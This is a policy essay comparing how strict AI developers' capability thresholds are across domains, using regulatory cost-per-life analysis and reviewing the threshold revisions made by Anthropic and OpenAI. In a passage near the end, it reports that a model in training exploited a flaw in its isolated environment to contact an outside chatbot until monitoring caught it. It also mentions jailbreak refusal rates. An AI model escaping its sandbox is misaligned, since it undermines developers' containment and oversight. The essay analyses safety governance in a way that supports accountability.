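By this test, Morrall's 1986 table contains no inconsistency. The most expensive issued rule cost $132 million per life saved and the cheapest rejected one cost $142 million, so a single cutoff of $140 million would have produced all 34 decisions. This doesn't prove that the agencies were consistent, because the table leaves out cheap measures that no agency formally proposed. All eight rejected rules also concerned cancer, so the table doesn't show what the agencies that regulate accident risks would have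 rejected.

Morrall's figures are also averages for whole rules, whereas the equal-cost rule depends on the cost of saving one more life. His example is a proposed rule on explosive grain dust. Large export elevators accounted for most of the lives saved and small country elevators for most of the cost. The rule's average cost per life saved looked reasonable, but the cost per life saved at the small elevators was much higher.

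In *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Resources for the Future, 1994), George Van Houtven and Maureen Cropper estimated the cutoffs directly. They collected the costs and benefits of the options EPA had considered for asbestos, pesticides and toxic air pollutants, including those it rejected, and calculated what value per cancer case avoided best predicted EPA's choices.

| Program | What the law said about cost | Implied value per cancer case (1989 dollars) |
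|---|---|---|
| Asbestos products | EPA must weigh it | $49 million |
| Pesticides, for people who apply them | EPA must weigh it | $52 million |
| Toxic air pollutants | EPA must ignore it | $15 million |

These cutoffs differ by a factor of about 3.5, far less than the costs of the rules themselves. The gap between agencies was probably wider. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, found that agencies with an explicit value of life had recently converged on $1 million to $2 million. If those agencies applied these values, EPA was at least seven times as strict in the programs that Van Houtven and Cropper studied. Governments have therefore not achieved equal strictness, but a gap of perhaps tenfold fits the evidence better than the thousandfold gap that people often cite.

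If an AI developer published only the cost of the safeguards it uses, outsiders would face the same problem they have with Morrall's table. They would also need to know which safeguards the developer rejected in each domain, what those would have cost and how much harm they would have prevented.

### Causes of the differences, and whether AI companies share them

Morrall attributes much of the gap in cost per life saved between cancer rules and accident rules to the laws behind them. Safety laws usually require rules to be "reasonable" or "practicable," while many health laws require absolute or nearly absolute protection. Van Houtven and Cropper's results complicate this explanation, because EPA was least strict under the one law that required it to ignore cost, and it seems to have weighed cost anyway.

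In 1987, a court ruled that EPA had improperly considered cost in setting limits on toxic air pollutants. From then on, EPA always regulated a source that exposed anyone to a cancer risk above 1 in 10,000, whatever the cost. Below that level, it still acted as if preventing a cancer case was worth $15 million. Another court overturned EPA's asbestos ban, partly because EPA had given too little weight to the cost.

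AI companies can't blame unequal strictness on statutes, as regulators can, because California's SB 53 doesn't forbid them to weigh cost in one domain while requiring it in another. But their own policies can create a similar problem. For example, Anthropic's sabotage and AI research thresholds set different burdens of proof, which could make one stricter than the other.

Having separate agencies also contributed to the differences in cost per life saved. Morrall found that the rules of the three transport agencies were about 83 times as cost-effective as those of OSHA, the workplace safety agency. The differences within agencies were even larger, with one OSHA rule costing 185 times as much per life saved as another. An AI company's leadership decides on all of its thresholds, so it avoids the problem of separate agencies, but OSHA's record suggests that a single decision-maker isn't enough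 to make them equally strict. The problem remains across the industry because each company sets its own thresholds.

Differences in the evidence for each risk affect AI companies more than they affected regulators. Regulators can count car crashes, but they often have to estimate cancer risks from animal experiments. Some cautiously used the highest estimate available, which made the cancer rules stricter. AI developers have some crime figures for cyber risks but almost no record for biological weapons, so if they habitually assumed the worst when data is missing, they would be stricter on biology without having decided to be.

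Morrall also suspects that public fear of cancer led to extreme regulation, although he didn't test this. Pandemics and rogue AI frighten people more than phishing does, and that fear could influence developers, their experts and the politicians who watch them in the same way.

The agencies were also more concerned about individuals at high risk than about small risks to many people. In Van Houtven and Cropper's study, the cancer risk to people who apply pesticides (a median lifetime risk of 1 in 1,000) influenced EPA's bans, but the risk to people who eat treated food (a median of 1 in 100 million) did not. AI developers are less likely to make this distinction, because they can rarely tell in advance whom an attack would harm.

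Central review may reduce inconsistency. In 1981, President Reagan ordered agencies to issue new rules only if the benefits exceeded the costs, as far as the law allowed, and OMB checked their work. Morrall, who worked in the office that did the checking, found that the variance in cost per life among issued rules then fell by two-thirds. His sample had only 11 rules from before the order and 15 from after, and excluding the 1979 cattle-feed ban, the variance fell by only about 40 percent. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already reviews evidence from several domains, but to do what OMB did, it would need an estimate of cost and harm for each safeguard.

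## Commercial value as a pressure toward lenient thresholds

AI companies sell the abilities they are supposed to limit, which puts them under a pressure that US regulatory agencies did not face. If they give in to it, their thresholds should be most lenient for the abilities that earn the most money. The published record shows that the pressure is real but only partly supports this prediction.

### Why the pressure would differ by domain

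A model that is good at writing software is usually good at finding flaws in it too. When OpenAI first warned that Astra might be dangerous, it reported large advances in both coding and cybersecurity. Coding is a main source of revenue, so a filter that blocks hacking may drive away some of a company's best customers. AI research ability matters to developers mostly because they use it themselves, and restricting it would slow work on their next model. But few customers need to know how to make a virus more dangerous, so blocking that knowledge would lose developers little revenue.

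This contrast is weaker than it used to be. OpenAI now sells a life-sciences model, GPT-6 Rosalind, to vetted customers at three times the price of its predecessor, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Biological filters also cause some trouble for ordinary customers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) how Anthropic's staff have to deal with false alarms and requests for exemptions.

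He wants safety policies to achieve the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain." He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake, but expects very burdensome rules to provoke a backlash or lead staff to follow a rule's wording instead of its purpose. This resembles the equal-cost rule, except that it counts the company's costs instead of society's, which can be very different.

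Suppose a cyber filter removes half of the expected harm. It costs $10 million a year to run and causes honest users $40 million of inconvenience. The developer also loses $250 million in profit because customers move to a rival. Most of that is not a loss to society, since the rival gains it.

- Counting costs to society: ($10 million + $40 million) ÷ 0.5 = $100 million
- Counting costs to the developer: ($10 million + $250 million) ÷ 0.5 = $520 million

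A developer that considered only its own costs would therefore allow about five times as much harm before it added the filter. The gap is widest where customers can most easily switch to a rival. If attackers also switched, the filter would prevent less harm, which is a legitimate reason for a later trigger. But if half of the prevented attacks moved to the rival's model, the first figure would rise only to $200 million.

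Commercial pressure toward lenient thresholds differs between domains only if their safeguards differ. A filter can block one subject while the rest of the model stays on sale, but a pause stops the whole model, so it costs the same revenue whether biology or hacking triggered it. Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, crossing its higher thresholds for either weapons or AI research could have led to a pause, and Karnofsky says crossing either one could have been extremely damaging to the company.

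### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Setting a higher threshold for a profitable ability can be justified. People usually pay for an ability because it is useful, and the equal-cost rule allows more harm where safeguards deprive users of more benefit. A company may also have reason to raise a threshold if it discovers that the original was badly written.

The timing of a revision is, by itself, weak evidence that commercial pressure caused it. Companies tend to revise a threshold as their models approach it. That is when they have most to gain from moving it, but also when staff first have to apply it to a real model and discover the flaws in its wording.

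The direction of threshold revisions is evidence of whether commercial value influences them, because honest corrections should sometimes make thresholds stricter. If commercial value explains the leniency, we would expect companies to loosen their cyber and AI research thresholds more than their biological ones. An honest revision is easier to recognize when the company publishes an estimate of how much harm the old and new wording would each allow. The most useful evidence comes from cases where acting on a danger would cost a company money.

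### The revisions so far

The table lists the main changes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made to what they cover and when they act.

| Date | Company and domain | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic, self-replication | Threshold becomes a checkpoint | Looser | The ability did not call for stricter safeguards |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, AI research | New threshold | Stricter | Progress could outpace the evaluation of risks |
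| March 2025 | Anthropic, weapons | New threshold for help to state programs with moderate resources | Stricter | To clarify when stronger safeguards are needed |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, persuasion | Removed from the framework | Looser | Other policies deal with it |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, security | Standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Insiders add little to the risks concerned |
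| February 2026 | Anthropic, cyber | Removed from the policy | Looser | None in the policy |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, novel weapons | Model must substitute for scarce experts | Looser | To "better track the threat model of concern" |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, AI research | Progress must also double its fastest earlier pace | Looser | To identify the start of runaway acceleration |

Commercial value doesn't explain the pattern of changes well, because only two of the six looser changes concern cyber or AI research. The others concern weapons, self-replication, persuasion and security. The timing, however, fits pressure that grew as models improved. Both stricter changes came before the middle of 2025, and all three changes in 2026 were looser. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause unilaterally that year.

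Cyber best fits the suspicion that commercial value leads companies to set lenient thresholds. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic removed the entry when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, two months before it announced a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it. Anthropic says its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. Its definition of these risks refers to threats such as human extinction, so a large rise in ordinary cybercrime might not qualify. That may be the real reason cyber was left out, but Anthropic doesn't give it as the reason.

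The suspicion that commercial value leads to lenient thresholds fits Anthropic's rewrite of its novel-weapons threshold less well. Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that many existing models met the old wording, read literally, and it changed the text the next month. It had little money at stake, because blocking this ability should drive away few customers and crossing the threshold wouldn't have forced it to pause. A more cautious company might still have acted on the literal wording until the new text was ready.

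Anthropic changed the security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4. It explained that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around the filters, which it considered likelier than an employee stealing the model. The argument is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to comply with it.

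Karnofsky says he began pushing for the February rewrite a year before it happened, and that waiting until the last moment would have set a worse example. But he also says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions.

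### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's ratings before Astra allow a comparison between biology and cyber. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent as High for biology in July 2025, a month after warning that this might happen. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports a similar warning about cyber in December. OpenAI gave its first High rating for cyber in February 2026, seven months after the one for biology.

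Rating cyber later than biology protected OpenAI's coding business, but its models' hacking abilities had also improved quickly. GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. A company with no commercial motive might have done the same.

Astra was a harder test, because OpenAI paused part of its own work over it. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back. It released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after warning on August 7 that the model might be Critical for cyber.

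The evidence for the rating was strong. OpenAI reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could take over the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI could have kept much of this to itself and rated the model High, which would have let the company continue development without interruption.

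The version of GPT-6 Astra on general sale could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

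In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and monitoring would stop some of the requests that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, but it was assessing its own work when the product was ready to release.

OpenAI also began rewriting the framework during the same weeks. Most of the Critical thresholds date from 2023, and the company said that recent progress called for a broader approach than the current text takes. It has good reasons to revise a document that no longer fits its models, but it is choosing the next thresholds knowing which of its products the old ones affect.

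By November, OpenAI was selling cyber capabilities more directly. Its *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber as a product launched on November 5, nine weeks after Astra's release.

### Clauses that refer to competitors

Competition can lead a company to loosen its safeguards without changing its thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its safeguards after a less careful rival's release, as long as doing so doesn't "meaningfully" increase the overall risk and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival.

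The reason for such a clause is that if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a strict filter inconveniences honest users and prevents little harm. The requirement to stay more protective keeps OpenAI's safeguards from becoming weaker than those of the least careful company, but that company can still lower the standard a long way.

The word "meaningfully" makes relaxing safeguards easier to justify as the total risk grows. Suppose relaxing OpenAI's filters would add $1 billion of cyber harm a year. If no other model were dangerous, that would be the whole risk. If a rival's model already added $50 billion a year, the same $1 billion would increase the total by only 2 percent, even though the victims would lose the same amount.

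Judging models by marginal risk can also let total risk rise with each release. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each adds safeguards only if its new model at least doubles an attacker's chance of success compared with the best model already available. The chance starts at 1 percent, and each release multiplies it by 1.5. After six releases it is 11.4 percent, and neither company has had to add safeguards. If the baseline had stayed fixed at 1 percent, the second release would have crossed the threshold by raising the chance to 2.25 percent.

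The baseline for judging new models rises faster in domains where companies release new abilities more often. If each release multiplied an attacker's chance of success by 1.5, with releases every two months in cyber and once a year in biology, that chance would rise more than elevenfold in cyber in a year but only 1.5-fold in biology. Even if the two thresholds were worded identically, the one for the more profitable ability would become more lenient without anyone intending it. Developers who block dangerous biological abilities also keep the biological baseline from rising, unless someone releases a capable model that users can download.

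Anthropic limits this kind of reasoning more than OpenAI does. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain how it compares with competitors, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Another of its clauses instead puts pressure on Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so. The pressure is weak because Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime.

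### When companies accepted a cost

Several companies have given up something valuable in the domains where commercial interests are suspected of making thresholds more lenient. For example, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although no threshold required this and the company could have sold access to many more customers.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, while the previous model had scored 33 percent. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. It then released the weights, so it can't restrict who uses the remaining ability.

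OpenAI stopped work again soon after Astra's release. On September 20, a model in training used a flaw in its isolated environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added protections.

On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. The wait affects the ability developers value most for their own work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic's policy did not require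 it, even though the company had reported meeting its AI research threshold three weeks earlier.

These cases show that companies sometimes accept a serious cost to restrict a profitable ability. But only the pauses over Astra followed from a capability threshold. Companies may be willing to restrict such abilities case by case while avoiding written rules that would force them to, as Anthropic appears to have done on cyber. Voluntary restrictions still give customers and the public some protection, but a company can end them without breaking a promise. Caution can also be good for business, because it may reassure customers and regulators.

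### Pressure and motive

The best direct evidence of commercial pressure comes from Karnofsky, who saw Anthropic's decisions from the inside. He describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's models lacked the abilities that would have required a pause, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He isn't neutral, since he works for Anthropic and was defending a policy he had led. People under pressure can also misjudge how much it affects them.

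His solution was to attach milder consequences to crossing a threshold, so that the company could describe its models more honestly. Anthropic's later announcement that it had met its AI research threshold is consistent with this, since the same finding could have required a pause under the old policy. Companies may therefore assess their models more honestly when thresholds have milder consequences, but such thresholds also do less to limit harm.

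There is less evidence about other companies. xAI comes closest to the suspicious pattern, because it removed its cyber thresholds without a clear explanation the month after it released a model that exceeded them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for its Preparedness Framework in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the newspaper is right, a reorganization doesn't show why a company chose a particular threshold.

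Outsiders rarely see the drafts a company rejected, the revenue it expected to lose or the advice its leaders ignored. A company could publish the same explanation whether it moved a threshold for money or for a good reason. OpenAI's new framework will be a better test than most earlier revisions because it will probably change several domains at once. If it raises the level of ability that triggers safeguards in cyber and AI research but not in biology, and gives no estimate of the harm this allows, commercial pressure will be a much more convincing explanation for the change.

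## Reasons to make thresholds unequal on purpose

A developer may have better reasons than revenue for being stricter in one domain than in another. Besides the cost of safeguards, the main reasons are that some disasters kill many people at once, some harms can't be undone, some abilities also help defenders, some dangers are very hard to estimate, and some victims never agreed to the risk. Several of these are reasons to calculate expected harm more carefully. After that, a developer's thresholds could look different and still be equally strict. The rest are reasons to accept less expected harm in one domain than in another.

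### One large disaster or many small ones

Many people feel that one event that kills a million people is worse than a million separate deaths. Safety regulators can build that view into a frequency-number curve, or FN curve, which shows how often accidents at a site kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and a site fails if its curve rises above the line at any point. The line usually has this form:

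highest acceptable frequency of N or more deaths = C ÷ N^α

C sets the overall strictness, and α sets how steeply the line falls. If α is 1, accidents with ten times the deaths may happen a tenth as often. This slope is neutral about size, because the regulator accepts the same number of expected deaths from each tenfold range of accident sizes. If α is 2, accidents with ten times the deaths may happen only a hundredth as often, so the regulator accepts fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones.

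The table applies both slopes to HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, which is 1 in 5,000 a year.

| Deaths in one accident | Neutral slope (α = 1) | Averse slope (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

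HSE itself set only the first row. It based the limit on a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered sites with major accident hazards and extended the limit with the neutral slope. In it, HSE also told inspectors to rely on expected deaths, because researchers had questioned giving large accidents extra weight.

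The Netherlands chose the averse slope, with an α of 2 and a C of 1 in 1,000 for each industrial installation, according to the course notes *Flood risk evaluation*. At 50 deaths, that gives a limit of 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times as strict as the British one. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* calls the Dutch criterion so restrictive that its merits are in question.

The slope could matter more to an AI threshold than almost anything else. A tolerance of 70 expected deaths a year allows one extra attack that kills 100,000 people in about 1,400 years. If a developer drew a risk-averse line starting from attacks that kill 100 people, it could accept only one such attack in about 1.4 million years, so its threshold would be 1,000 times as strict. If the line started from attacks that kill 1,000 people, the threshold would be 100 times as strict. The theory doesn't determine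 the right starting point.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein supports catastrophe aversion with an example discussed in Rheinberger and Treich's *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2016). One problem has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, and another is certain to kill 200. Both cause 200 expected deaths, but Sunstein would deal with the less likely one first. He argues that losing about two-thirds of the US population would do society much more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people.

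He is probably right about the damage, but that isn't necessarily a reason to reject expected harm. A country that lost most of its people would also lose most of its doctors, farmers and engineers, and many survivors would then die too. A full estimate of h, the harm from a success, would include those later deaths. Strictly speaking, aversion to catastrophe is whatever preference remains after the analyst counts them.

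Surveys offer little support for that remaining preference. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, people preferred to gamble on a large loss rather than accept a smaller, more certain one with the same expected deaths. Only three showed aversion to catastrophe, and three were mixed. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the best-known experiment, 72 percent of people chose the certain option when researchers described it in terms of lives saved, but only 22 percent chose the same option when it was described in terms of deaths. Most of the studies used scenarios with fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence about pandemics.

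Aversion to catastrophe can also conflict with fairness. Suppose a coin toss decides whether two people both live or both die. In a second arrangement, it decides which one dies. Each person has the same chance of survival either way, but someone averse to catastrophe prefers the second arrangement, which guarantees a death and leaves the survivor to grieve. Someone averse to catastrophe would also be indifferent between the second arrangement and a third in which one particular person is certain to die, since exactly one person dies in each.

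### Harm that can't be undone

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch considers biological, chemical and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes as long as the company keeps the model's weights and only sells access. He argues that small-scale misuse will probably happen first and attract notice, and the company can then withdraw the model before anyone misuses it on a large scale.

The argument works better for cyber than for biology. Criminals attempt so many cyberattacks that some early ones should come to light. A biological attacker might give no warning, because the first successful attack could be the one that starts a pandemic. The company could still withdraw the model, but that wouldn't stop the pathogen from spreading. If a model had escaped its developer's control and copied itself elsewhere, the company couldn't withdraw it.

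OpenAI's framework allows the company to cite how often people got around the filters on earlier models as evidence for its safeguards. Stein-Perlman doubts that this is good evidence that a new model's filters would stop a skilled team that keeps trying to break them. It might be enough for abilities where a few misuses are acceptable, but not for those where a single team could cause a catastrophe.

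A developer can include recovery in its estimate of expected harm. N × P × h gives a yearly rate, which assumes that the model stays available all year. For example, a model that adds cyber harm at a rate of $1.2 billion a year would add the full $1.2 billion only if it stayed available for the whole year.

- If the company notices the misuse and withdraws the model after two months, the total is $200 million.
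- If the weights are public and criminals use them for two years, the total is $2.4 billion.

The release condition therefore changes total harm twelvefold solely through how long the model stays available. The factor of 2 that Anterola and colleagues assign to downloadable weights applies to harm per year, so it would be an additional multiplier. A company that can reliably withdraw a model after two months could allow six times the yearly rate of cyber harm as one whose model stays available for a year, without allowing more harm in total.

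However, the warning may not come. Crime figures are too rough to reveal an extra $1.2 billion, so the company would have to find the misuse in its own records. Criminals can make that harder by spreading their work over many accounts or several companies' models. Withdrawing a popular model would also be expensive, so managers might wait for stronger evidence. A developer that wants credit for being able to recover could test how long its staff take to find misuse that testers have planted, and commit to a deadline for acting on any misuse they find.

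OpenAI considers irreversibility when deciding which dangers to track, but its framework doesn't specify whether irreversible harms should have stricter thresholds than reversible ones.

### Help for defenders

A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who maintain the software. A developer might therefore set a higher capability threshold for cyber than it would if it considered only the harm from attacks.

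The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing, a program that gave about 50 organizations access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and these organizations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The model also helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

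Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. By May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. Anthropic explained that maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but admitted that many were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of repairs strange and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. He also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

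The backlog has since grown. As of November 2, maintainers had fixed 629 of 5,087 reported flaws of all severities, or about 12 percent (Anthropic, 2026). That share may understate their progress because some reports were recent, and some of the 3,225 sent without an independent check may be false alarms. However, a released fix protects only the people who install it.

A model that is better at finding software flaws can leave users worse off until they install the repairs. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average. Suppose users take another four weeks to install the repair. If attackers and defenders receive the model on the same day and immediately find the same flaw, users are exposed for six weeks. Giving defenders the model six weeks earlier would prevent that exposure.

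This is a good argument for giving defenders access first, but a weaker one for a more lenient threshold. Anthropic gave defenders access first with Glasswing, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar program meant to close a "growing defense gap." Defenders also may not always need the most dangerous model. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws. They worked faster than the open-source maintainers largely because they were fixing their own code.

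Phishing and email fraud work by deceiving people, so repairing software also does little to stop them. They account for about half of the added harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimate. Glasswing's results can't show that defenders will offset that half, though other uses of AI might offset it.

Benefits to defenders reduce net harm, so estimates of expected harm should include them. A developer that subtracts these benefits in cyber has to subtract them in biology too, where a capable model might speed up work on vaccines. Counting benefits only in the domain where it has customers would make that threshold look stricter than it is.

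### Dangers that are hard to estimate

When the likelihood of an event is very uncertain, HSE assumes that it will happen and concentrates on the consequences. An AI developer that did this for biological weapons would stop estimating the chance of an attack and add safeguards as soon as a model could plausibly help with one. For cyber, it would wait until the estimated harm reached the most it was willing to tolerate.

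Some of this caution already follows from basing thresholds on expected harm. Suppose three equally credible experts estimate that a model would cause 7, 70 and 700 expected deaths a year. The middle estimate is 70, but the average is 259, so a developer with a tolerance of 100 should add safeguards even though two of the three experts put the risk below that limit. Wide uncertainty often raises the average because an estimate of 70 deaths can be too low by hundreds but too high by at most 70.

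A developer might look beyond expected harm and add safeguards even when the average estimate is below its tolerance. With a tolerance of 300, for example, it might act because one expert's estimate is 700. This is defensible when a mistake would be permanent, but people can imagine a catastrophe in any domain. If the developer always uses the worst credible estimate, it may set the strictest threshold for one domain only because the experts there imagine worse outcomes.

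False alarms also have a cost. Suppose a biological filter costs legitimate researchers $100 million a year for each model, and only one in 50 of the models that trigger it is dangerous. Researchers then lose $5 billion a year for each dangerous model the filter covers. That would be worth paying to prevent a pandemic, but not to prevent an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. The lost research could also include treatments that would have saved lives.

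A developer that calls its threshold precautionary still faces this trade-off, because it has to decide how unlikely a danger must be before it stops adding safeguards.

### Consent and fairness

HSE's limit on a person's yearly risk of death is ten times as strict for members of the public as for workers. The stricter limit applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society." Limits can also depend on how vulnerable people are. Koessler and colleagues give the example of oil and gas facilities in the United States, which must meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

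Neither rule minimizes expected deaths. A regulator that cared only about expected deaths would leave a pipeline near a school if moving it put slightly more people at risk elsewhere. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff treats when people may impose risks on each other as a basic moral question, and argues that current methods of quantified risk assessment are inadequate for answering it.

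A developer has some reason to be stricter on biology than on cyber, because nobody can opt out of a pandemic, while some potential victims of cyberattacks can consent to part of the risk. A bank, for example, can decide how much of its business to put online, and it can pay for better security and insurance. But many victims of cyberattacks have no such choice, including patients whose hospital can't treat them because criminals have locked its computers.

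Consent and vulnerability are therefore better reasons to vary limits by victim than by domain. A developer that took them seriously might set a stricter limit for any attack on a hospital, whether with malware or a nerve agent, and a more lenient one for thefts from large companies.

### Telling a deliberate difference from an accidental one

Two thresholds can look unequal just because the developer has left something out of one of them. Suppose it requires safeguards once a model enables additional attacks that would do $400 million of harm a year in cyber, or $50 million in biology. Defenders offset half of the cyber harm, which leaves $200 million. The developer can also detect serious misuse and withdraw the model within three months, so only a quarter of that harm, $50 million, occurs. The thresholds are then equal, provided the biological figure needs no such corrections.

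If withdrawing the model would really take six months, the cyber figure would be $100 million. The cyber threshold would then be twice as lenient as the biological one, and the developer would need another reason for the difference. The table shows which reasons could justify it.

| Reason for a difference | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| A huge disaster causes further harm to society | Include in the harm per success |
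| The company can withdraw the model | Count only the time it is available |
| The model also helps defenders | Subtract the harm they prevent |
| Estimates vary widely | Average over the whole range |
| Many deaths at once seem worse than the same number apart | Exception to equal strictness |
| The developer wants more caution than the average estimate supports | Exception to equal strictness |
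| Victims did not consent or can't protect themselves | Exception to equal strictness |

For outsiders to recognize a deliberate exception, the developer would have to publish the following before a model comes near the threshold:

- the expected harm that each threshold allows, in a common unit and with a range, before and after corrections for recovery and benefits;
- how much stricter or more lenient it means to be in each domain, and why;
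- a general rule for when the exception applies;
- the evidence that would lead it to change the exception.

The general rule is the hardest part of a justification for unequal thresholds to make up afterward. Suppose a developer's rule is to be ten times as strict about any attack that could kill more than 1,000 people. Outsiders can check that it applies this factor to a cyberattack on a dam as well as to a pathogen, but not to a chemical attack that would kill 20. If it leaves out the dam, the rule doesn't explain why it is stricter on biology.

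Vague thresholds would make it impossible to check whether a developer had made one stricter on purpose. Stein-Perlman points out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01 percent of novices to create a threat or all of them. That is a 10,000-fold range, so nobody could tell if OpenAI had made the threshold ten times stricter.

A developer can't yet reliably estimate the harm from AI in biology or automated AI research. It could still publish its assumptions, such as the number of attempts and the deaths per attack, and how much extra caution it has added for uncertainty. Readers could disagree with the assumptions, but they would know which differences between thresholds the developer intended.

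Some biological estimates might help an attacker, so the developer couldn't publish them in full. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes how the company handles a similar problem with software flaws. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw while the details are secret, and anyone can check that the details match the fingerprint once they are released. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its biological estimates before testing a model and show the estimates only to an auditor, who could then confirm that the developer hadn't changed them after seeing the test results.
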